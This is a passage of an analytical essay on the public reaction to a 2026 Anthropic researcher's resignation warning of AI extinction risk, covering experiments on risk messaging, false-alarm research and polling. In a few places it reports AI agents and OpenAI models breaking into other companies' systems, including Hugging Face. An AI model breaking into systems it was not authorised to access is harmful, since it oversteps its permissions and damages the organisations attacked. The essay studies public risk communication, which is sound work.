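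Coxon's argument was narrower than many of the headlines. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate under the pressure of competition, not fake. He said researchers can see the danger but continue because they expect a rival to go faster if they stop. He thought Anthropic's efforts were genuine, but that no company could develop superhuman AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

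Coxon also made a claim about his colleagues: that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Several of them supported him:

- Evan Hubinger said Coxon was correct and gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade.
- Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".
- Samuel Marks, also a safety researcher there, echoed it.

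Of the three, only Hubinger is reported to have given a probability, and his was for a longer period than Coxon's. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about a 4% chance by the end of 2030. The chance by then would be lower if most of the danger came later, when AI is more capable. According to The Straits Times, Hubinger also said that the risk from current models was low. A reader who saw only that a senior Anthropic researcher had agreed with Coxon could easily have assumed a higher probability and an earlier date than Hubinger gave.

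The three supporters all work on safety at one company. Their statements are good evidence that some people there are afraid, but people who choose to work on AI safety are probably more worried than most of their colleagues. Agreement among these three can't show what AI developers in general believe.

### What critics replied

Some of Coxon's opponents attacked him personally. Marcus defended him against people who had misstated how long Coxon worked at Anthropic, described him as an entry-level employee, or called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus valued the thread because it showed what people at the two companies were thinking.

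But Marcus separates what Coxon could know from what he couldn't. Coxon could describe the mood at two labs and the progress he had seen there. Whether a superintelligent machine could kill every human also depends on things like war, supply chains and how governments respond, and building language models gives nobody special knowledge of those. The same distinction applies to Hubinger's 10%.

Marcus's main objection is still that nobody has explained how a superintelligent machine would kill everyone. He considers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best attempt he has seen, but finds its account unconvincing. People who fear superintelligence often reply that a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can still expect to lose. This comparison explains why a detailed plan may be too much to ask for. But chess players start with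 equal forces and the game ends when one loses the king, while a machine would start with few physical resources and would have to kill billions of scattered people. Neither side has shown how much intelligence could make up for those disadvantages.

Marcus was also partly answering an argument Coxon hadn't made. He assumed Coxon's reasoning resembled the book's, though he noted that Coxon hadn't set it out. But Marcus has been consistent on the larger point. In 2023 he told the news agency AFP that fears of extinction might be "overblown", while already calling for more caution in developing AI (The Star, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, 2023).

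In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball is more critical of the journalists and was dismayed that so few of them questioned whether Coxon and Hubinger were qualified to predict human extinction. According to Ball, the prevailing assumption was that the people who make the technology must know best. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only express shock. Ball thinks the industry has taught the public to react this way by presenting its engineers as geniuses whose work nobody else can understand.

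Ball is right that a presenter should ask how anyone arrived at 10%. But a weak interview doesn't make the estimate wrong, and the industry can't have set the terms of the debate alone. Warnings about superintelligence were circulating well before most of today's labs became powerful, and Ball mentions two of the best-known sources, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling AI.

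### Why Coxon's post travelled further than earlier ones

Earlier resignations from AI labs over safety drew far less attention. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with those of Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma. The table adds Hubinger's reply, using the count shown when Marcus reproduced it.

| Post | Date | Main statement | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
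| Coxon, leaving Anthropic | September 2026 | The labs are "gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million within days |
| Hubinger, supporting Coxon | September 2026 | The chance of extinction within a decade is above 10% | 37.2 million |
| Leike, leaving OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety has "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Sharma, leaving Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |

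X counts views, and one person can view a post several times, so the figures don't show how many people saw each post. Huamani nevertheless writes that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people, and Lichtenberg at one point refers to 100 million accounts. The counts also cover different lengths of time, and the figures for Leike and Sharma come only from Lichtenberg. Still, Coxon's post had about 16 times as many views as Leike's and 100 times as many as Sharma's, and these problems are unlikely to explain differences that large.

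Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's and concludes that the timing made the difference. By September 2026 many Americans had turned against data centres, and politicians of both parties were ready to respond. Timing probably mattered, but the messages were less alike than Lichtenberg suggests. Leike complained about a company's priorities, while Coxon said that its staff thought everyone might die by 2030. Coxon also posted soon after AI models had broken into real systems, and current colleagues backed him within a day or so. Three resignations are too few to tell how much each factor contributed.

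The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein theorize that such a message can grow through what they call an availability cascade. People tend to judge a danger as more likely when examples of it come easily to mind. When many people talk about a danger, it comes to mind more easily, so more people find it plausible and talk about it too. Repetition alone makes the claim seem more plausible, whereas in an information cascade people copy others because they reasonably take others' choices as evidence.

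When outlets republish news agency reports, repetition can look like confirmation. Fortune published the Associated Press's report on Coxon, and The Straits Times published AFP's. Someone who read both, then saw clips of his television interviews and a senator's reaction, would have encountered the same warning at least four times, though nearly all of it came from Coxon's posts. Only colleagues such as Hubinger and Benton added their own accounts.

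An availability cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The effect of a post's popularity on its credibility can be written as

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{viral})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{viral})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{viral}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{viral}\mid\text{false})}$$

The last fraction compares how often true and false warnings of this kind go viral. If both go viral equally often, the fraction is 1, and 100 million views shouldn't change a reader's opinion. If true warnings are one and a half times as likely to go viral, because colleagues publicly confirm them, a reader who gave the warning a 10% chance of being true should raise that to about 14%. But a reader who has already taken the colleagues' statements into account shouldn't count them again through the number of views. If false warnings spread more easily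 because they are more frightening, popularity should make a reader slightly less confident in the warning.

The accusation that such warnings are a marketing stunt can spread in the same way. It is short and easy to remember, and it appeals to people who want to seem hard to fool. People who have heard it many times may find it convincing without having checked how the labs behave.

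## What experiments and false alarms in other fields show about overstated warnings

Critics say overstated warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. They also say people will ignore later warnings once enough earlier ones have failed, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Researchers have tested the distraction claim directly, in experiments on messages about AI, but evidence on the cry-wolf effect comes almost entirely from other fields, mainly weather forecasting.

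### Extinction headlines and present harms

In June 2023 an editorial in the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. It concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", according to *Big bang, low bar*, an article on assessing risks in public debate.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether stories about existential risk from AI reduce concern about its present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT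 rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effects on ratings of present harms were less consistent:

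| Rating of present harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the claim about distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it didn't reappear three weeks later in a larger experiment. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four results would appear significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

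People in these experiments could rate every danger highly, because worrying about one didn't leave them less able to worry about another. Newspapers and legislatures have limited space and time, so the attention they give one risk can displace another. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments are good evidence that extinction stories don't make individual readers care less about bias or job losses, but they can't rule out Marcus's complaint that talk of AGI diverted governments' attention.

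Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms, which is odd because the question asked how large the impact would be if the outcome occurred. They may not have taken the catastrophe literally, or the ten-point scale may not have let them rate one outcome as thousands of times worse than another.

### Messages that move people to act

A warning can change what people believe without making them act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would make Americans more likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 people in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four random messages each time, so a typical respondent saw each message about three times.

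Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, while those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method only ranks messages against one another, so a message that comes last may still persuade people. The lower rankings also depended on wording. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the ranking of the whole mental health theme. People's choices in a survey also may not predict what they do. Focus group participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

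Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI, and the paper recommends campaigns about everyday harms. The results suit that strategy. But the authors also take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want warnings about it to fail. To explain the results, they suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced, but they acknowledge that no experiment has tested these explanations for AI.

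A longer argument can change people's estimates much more than a headline does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20% lowered them.

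These people chose to attend and were already far more worried than most. The survey had no comparison group, and because it was taken at the end of the event, it can't show whether the change lasted. Newcomers and experts may have differed because the newcomers heard good arguments that the experts already knew, or because the newcomers were less able to spot weak ones.

### Nearer dates and company leaders

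Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, found little sign that giving an early date for AGI creates the urgency that might push governments to act. In their March 2024 experiment with 2,440 American adults, three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group read no date.

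In UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), forecasts with earlier dates generally didn't increase worry about losing jobs or support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry, perhaps because people found it more believable. That doesn't prove the 2060 forecast worked better than the 2026 one, since a significant effect and a non-significant one can be almost the same size. Still, this evidence suggests that a forecaster who names too early a date gains little support and gives critics a deadline to check. People may find near dates more credible now than they did in early 2024, after two more years of rapid progress.

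There is less evidence on how people react when the warning comes from the head of an AI company. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

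For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no figure. The incident may explain only part of that effect, because the firm also changed other parts of the script, such as admitting that the risks sounded like science fiction, and didn't assign people to the two versions at random. Participants in the July groups supported the six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe, so campaigners for those policies may not need the most frightening warnings.

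A better test would randomly vary who gives the warning. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes such an experiment. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each looked for 40 seconds at a mock social media post about an AI risk, attributed to one of six sources, including AI companies, governments and scientists. Zhang has released the data with a description of the design but no findings.

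People can also distrust AI without hearing a warning from a lab. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) describes a spring 2024 experiment in which 1,491 Americans read short texts about scientific advances. Half read about AI and half about other research in the same three fields. Readers trusted the AI advances less, by 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in linguistics and 1.22 in dating. Some of this gap probably comes from the examples, since the dating texts compared chatbot companions with research on the brain chemistry of love. But a critic who blames the labs' warnings for public distrust has to show that the warnings reduced trust that was already low.

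None of these experiments gave people a series of warnings and let them see that some were false alarms. Forecasters and psychologists have studied that situation with weather warnings.

### Tornado warnings

Forecasters measure false alarms with the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that aren't followed by the event:

$$\text{false alarm ratio} = \frac{\text{warnings with no event}}{\text{all warnings}}$$

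About three-quarters of US tornado warnings have been false alarms. This false alarm ratio doesn't count tornadoes that struck without a warning, so a forecaster could get a low ratio just by warning very rarely.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false alarm ratios. After adjusting for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

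This is the best evidence that false alarms can lead to deaths, because it is based on actual casualties, but it doesn't show what people did when the sirens sounded. Areas with many false alarms may also have storms that are harder to forecast, and residents there might get worse warnings in other ways.

Surveys of residents are less consistent. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found in *Cry Wolf Effect?* that neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people in the southeastern United States took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their beliefs about false alarms did not correlate with the local record. Surprisingly, those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

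An earlier survey also found that people didn't know their county's false alarm ratio, but there the ratio did predict how they responded. It is hard to see how unnoticed false alarms could put people off. People might have copied neighbours who ignored sirens, or the counties might have differed in some other way. Together, the two surveys suggest that any cry-wolf effect among the public is modest and doesn't depend on people knowing the actual ratio.

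Reducing false alarms has drawbacks too. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters started requiring stronger evidence before issuing a warning. Because their skill hadn't improved, they issued fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that having fewer false alarms had merit. But in the 2009 study, false alarms and shorter notice affected casualties by about the same amount, which suggests that trading one for the other wouldn't save many lives.

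### Salting roads with and without probabilities

Laboratory experiments can control the number of false alarms, which surveys can't. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated brought a large penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. The researchers varied how often a computer aid advised salting on nights that then stayed above freezing.

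The experiment had 354 participants and found a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. A very high rate of false alarms led to worse decisions, but so did a very low one, because an aid that rarely gives a false alarm will also fail to warn on some freezing nights. Reducing false alarms slightly made no significant difference. Telling people the chance of freezing helped more, improving both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

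A related experiment with the same task gives an idea of the size of the benefit. Salting cost $1,000 and the penalty was $6,000. These are the shares of nights on which people salted, counting only nights when it was the right choice:

| What people saw | Smaller forecast errors | Larger forecast errors |
|---|---|---|
| A single forecast, with or without advice | 63% | 58% |
| The chance of freezing as well | 64% | 72% |

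When the forecasts were less accurate, people who weren't shown the probability of freezing took fewer precautions, as the cry-wolf effect predicts, while people who were shown it took more. Some of that increase may have come from higher probabilities of freezing in the less accurate series, which only the second group could see.

But on nights with a 17% to 23% chance of freezing, when salting was just worth the money, people who saw the percentage salted *less* often than the others. A chance of one in five apparently looked small enough to ignore. People who warn about AI could have the same problem, because an honest estimate of 5% or 10% may sound reassuring to someone who hasn't thought about the size of the loss. Adding a recommendation might help, since forecasts in another experiment that gave both a probability and a recommendation kept most of the advantages of each.

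### When a warning is worth giving

The computer aid in the salting experiments used a standard rule for deciding when a precaution is worthwhile. Let *C* be the cost of the precaution, *L* the loss it would avoid, and *p* the probability of the event. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pL*, while taking the precaution costs *C* whatever happens. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

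$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If a precaution costs $1 and prevents a $20 loss, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above 1/20, or 5%. At exactly 5%, an average of 19 in every 20 warnings will be followed by nothing. The 20 precautions cost $20 and the one that was needed saves $20, so people break even. At 10%, the same 20 precautions would save $40 on average, although 18 of them would still look wasted.

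Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. They suppose that six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to help, and that a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each. The cost is then $60 and the loss $600, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf. Up to nine in ten of his warnings could be false and the villagers would still be right to come, but in the fable they stop coming after two or three false alarms.

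A high false alarm ratio is therefore poor evidence that someone exaggerated. By the same rule, exaggeration does immediate harm when it leads people to take a precaution that isn't worthwhile. If the true probability is 2% and the warning says 20%, listeners who trust it spend 1 on a precaution that saves only 0.4 on average. They lose an average of 0.6 each time, even if they keep trusting the warnings. If the true probability is 8% and the warning says 40%, the precaution is worthwhile anyway, so the exaggeration does no immediate harm, though listeners may trust the next warning less if nothing happens.

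Roulston and Smith then ask how a forecaster should behave if false alarms make people stop listening. In their simplest model, the share of people who respond equals the probability at which the forecaster starts to warn, so a forecaster who warns at a 5% chance gets a response from only 5% of people. They also assume that forecasts of every probability are equally common. Under these assumptions, the best threshold for warning is about 58%, even if the precaution costs almost nothing. This is close to the 60% that Britain's weather service used for early warnings of severe weather.

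That result seems to support labs keeping quiet until they are nearly sure only if high-probability forecasts are common, and for extreme events they are usually rare. When they are rare and listeners are very intolerant of false alarms, choosing the best threshold instead of *C/L* reduces average costs by less than 5%. The forecaster gains more trust by waiting, but is hardly ever confident enough to issue a warning that makes use of it. Roulston and Smith suggest that forecasters give their honest probability and leave the decision to the people who bear the costs. To issue a warning without a probability, the forecaster has to guess how much those people stand to lose and how many false alarms they will tolerate.

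### Swine flu and the year 2000 bug

In early 1976 a new swine flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. Health officials feared a pandemic like that of 1918, and President Gerald Ford backed a campaign to vaccinate every American. The pandemic never came, and the government suspended the campaign in December because some of the more than 40 million people vaccinated had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis.

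The vaccine doesn't explain why there was no pandemic, because the virus had not spread widely before vaccination began in October. People still disagree about whether the officials were wrong to act. Defenders say that making a vaccine takes months, so if officials had waited for certainty, it would have come too late for a real pandemic. Critics reply that the government could have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus reappeared. Under the cost-loss rule, the evidence in March may have justified paying for the vaccine without justifying giving it to 40 million people in the autumn.

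People disagree about how much the repairs for the year 2000 computer bug mattered. Sceptics point out that Italy and South Korea did much less to prepare than the United States or Britain and had few serious problems. Defenders of the repairs answer that countries which started late benefited from corrected software made elsewhere. Both sides could be partly right if the bug was a real danger to some systems but organisations spent too much checking the rest.

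### What carries over to AI

The cost-loss rule applies to AI whenever someone can estimate the costs, and it shows why the same probability can justify some precautions and not others. Suppose an AI-enabled attack would do 1,000 units of damage. Testing models before release costs 1 unit, halting their development costs 200, and either would prevent the attack. Testing is then worthwhile if the risk of an attack is above 0.1%, and a halt if it is above 20%. Someone who puts the risk at 5% should support the tests and oppose the halt. A campaigner therefore has a motive to exaggerate the risk when arguing for a halt, but doesn't need to when arguing only for tests.

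The rule is harder to apply to extinction. Even at Andrew Ng's odds of one in 10 million over a century, the expected loss is about 800 of the eight billion people now alive, which would justify some cheap precautions. If the loss is large enough, the rule can seem to justify almost any precaution, however unlikely the loss. But the rule assumes that the precaution works. If a precaution has only a one-in-ten chance of preventing the harm, the probability needed to justify it is ten times higher. Precautions can also create risks, as when a careful lab stops work and a careless one takes the lead. Nobody has reliable estimates of how well precautions against superintelligence would work or how much risk they would add, so the probability of extinction alone can't determine what governments should do.

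The evidence on false alarms is harder to apply to AI. People in tornado country may get several warnings a year, learn within an hour whether each was right, and know what to do when the next one comes. The most serious AI warnings have no deadline and no specific instructions for ordinary people. AI labs also sell products, unlike the weather service, so listeners may suspect their motives before any of their warnings has proved wrong.

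Lim and colleagues found that residents didn't know their local record. That finding probably does apply to AI, since people have also misremembered OpenAI's hedged warning about GPT-2. If trust depends on what people remember, a measured warning that others misreport could damage it as much as an exaggerated one.

Capability forecasts are more like weather forecasts, since lab leaders make many of them and some can be checked within months. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 was visibly wrong, and such a miss could make people doubt him on other subjects, including biological weapons, where he was largely right about the knowledge models would have. Researchers could test this by telling one group about the missed prediction and another about the successful one, then giving both the same new warning.

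## What polls and public behaviour show

Americans have become more negative about AI since 2021, and some commentators blame the labs. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* argues that the founders of AI companies repeatedly told people that AI could replace them or worse, and now seem baffled that the public believed it. Polls confirm that most Americans are worried about AI. They give less support to the claim that the labs' warnings caused the change in opinion, because much of it came before the most widely seen warning, and people have other reasons to dislike AI.

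### How opinion has moved

Only repeated questions can show a trend, and Our World in Data, a research website, notes that long-run, comparable polling on AI is rare. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent US surveys and finds more negative than positive views in all of them. One repeats a question that the Pew Research Center first asked in 2021, when about twice as many people were more concerned than excited about AI as were more excited than concerned. In June 2026 the figures were 52% and 9%, a ratio of nearly six to one. Pew slightly changed its introduction to the question between the two surveys.

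Answers to other repeated questions moved in the same direction. The share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points to 55% between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Gallup (2026) found that 79% expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 62% to 75%.

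Fear of extinction, by contrast, declined. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% chose one of the top two answers. In November, six months after the lab heads signed the extinction statement, YouGov put the figure at 43%. It was 36% in a smaller survey in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, so any fear the 2023 warnings caused didn't last.

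Fear has since risen among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups could hear the same warnings, so the warnings alone can't explain the split. Conservatives also heard President Trump call the warnings a hoax, and some liberals may have turned against AI because he supports it.

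YouGov's respondents are volunteers from an online panel, and Roser left out polls of that kind because they can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found 3% when it asked a random sample the same question. The trends in YouGov's polls are probably more reliable than the percentages in any one poll, since a steady bias would affect every poll in the same way.

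### How many people fear extinction

The share of Americans who report worry about human extinction from AI depends heavily on what pollsters ask. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September 2026 that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The next month, the poll described in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) found that only 33% saw a high risk of extinction.

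Even two questions about likelihood gave very different results. In an October 2025 survey cited in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In a May and June 2026 poll of registered voters, described in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% thought extinction likely. It is unlikely that fear of AI halved in eight months, because other polls showed Americans turning against it.

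"Concerned" is especially ambiguous, because people may be concerned about an outcome they expect or about one that is very unlikely but would be terrible. Someone who gives extinction a 2% chance could sensibly tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned. The 73% therefore can't show that most Americans share Evan Hubinger's estimate, or that they hold any particular estimate.

Most people who fear extinction from AI don't treat it as urgent, so the public hasn't simply adopted the labs' most extreme warning. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI. Ordinary dangers worry people more. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about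 people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so.

### Trust in companies, government and scientists

Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 45% had no trust at all in them and 29% had not much. This is some evidence against the idea that the public took their warnings at face value. People may still believe a warning from someone they distrust, particularly if it seems to hurt the speaker's own business. But the distrust could also be causing the fear, because a powerful technology is more alarming when the people who control it seem unreliable.

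Government fares little better. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults conducted in late September by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. It found that 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. Asked which party would handle it better, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither. Even so, about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

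In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind divides along party lines. It had seen similar trends in 2022, so the division is older than the recent warnings. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found in a May 2024 survey that people's general trust in science was associated with how concerned they were about AI.

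*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 national survey that measured trust in government, in AI companies and in AI itself. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support regulation, while those who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. Warnings might therefore increase support for regulation if they reduced trust in the companies, but decrease it if they reduced trust in government. These are correlations from a single year, so they can't show what would happen if trust changed. Still, critics who say that warnings damage public trust should specify whether they mean trust in government, in AI companies or in AI.

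### Other explanations for the change

Opposition to data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, is the clearest case of a backlash with a cause other than warnings about AI. According to Lichtenberg, opinion had been split evenly three ways before several pollsters found majority opposition in February and March 2026, half a year before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In March, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, most commonly citing electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%) (Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026)). By September, 77% were worried that electricity rates would rise.

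People can object to higher electricity bills without having heard of superintelligence. Fear of AI may still make them less willing to accept the costs, just as they might tolerate noise from a hospital more readily than noise from a casino. Conversely, anger about data centres may have helped Coxon's post to spread.

Differences between countries also complicate the idea that the labs' warnings make people fear AI. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive than negative about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports high levels of worry in Western countries. People in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the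 World Worse, Love It Anyway*). The labs' warnings were available everywhere, so hearing about them can't be enough to turn a country against AI. But Americans probably saw far more of them than most people elsewhere, and a critic could argue that this is why they worry more.

In the ABC poll, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, but only 49% said it was bad for them personally. This gap fits the critics' account, because people know from experience what AI does for them but learn about its effects on society largely from the news, which carries the warnings. The gap is modest, though, and could exist without exaggerated warnings, since someone whose own job is safe can correctly expect other people to lose theirs.

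Many people accept a specific prediction when they hear it. Nearly six in ten people in Britain agreed with Dario Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). But agreeing with a statement in a survey is easy, and some respondents may have first heard the forecast there.

### Before and after September 2026

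Researchers could look for an effect from Coxon's post of 8 September, because so many people saw it within days. The ideal evidence would be a poll already under way when it appeared. People interviewed on 7 September and on 10 September would differ mainly in whether they could have seen the post, since pollsters don't choose interview dates by opinion. The same poll run shortly before the post and again shortly after would be less precise but still useful.

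The closest pair comes from Reuters and the polling company Ipsos. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that their four-day September poll ended on the 20th. The table also gives two wider comparisons. The May figure comes from Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

| View | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August | 39% in September |
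| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% in March | 53% in September |
| AI is developing too fast (different pollsters) | 71% in May (Economist/YouGov) | 64% in September (AP-NORC) |

The Reuters/Ipsos rise is too small to count as a clear change. The September poll had a margin of error of three points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is

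$$\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2} \approx 4.2$$

The true change could therefore be anything from a one-point fall to a seven-point rise. The Quinnipiac figures don't suggest a jump either, but they are six months apart, so opinion could have improved over the summer and worsened again in September. The last row shows that most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast four months before Coxon resigned, but it can't show a fall, because the pollsters, samples and perhaps the wording differed.

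A modest effect is still plausible. YouGov polled Americans on 18–21 September and described their concerns as rising quickly (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after a week of warnings in Britain. But in September there was also news of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, and the heads of the labs called for a slowdown. Even if concern clearly rose that month, it would be hard to tell whether Coxon, other warnings or events caused the rise.

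Interviewing the same people repeatedly would help. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania questioned 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and reached 93% of them again in June and July. Another round after September could compare people who saw the warnings with people who didn't. Let *A* be the share of concerned people in the first group and *B* the share in the second, with 0 for before and 1 for after. The estimated effect is then

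$$(A_1 - A_0) - (B_1 - B_0)$$

If concern rose by six points among those who saw the warnings and by four among the rest, the estimated effect of the warnings would be two points. Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected everyone equally, such as electricity prices. This method works only if concern would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, and it might not have. In the late 2024 survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall. People who follow AI closely may react more strongly to all AI news, including news unrelated to the warnings. Experiments that assign messages at random avoid this problem, but they can't reproduce the effect of a post that colleagues, senators and television presenters are all discussing.

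### What people have done

Fear of AI hasn't kept most people from using it. In the October 2025 survey in which 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. In Britain, 42% of people deliberately limit their use of AI, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), but largely because of concerns about privacy and security.

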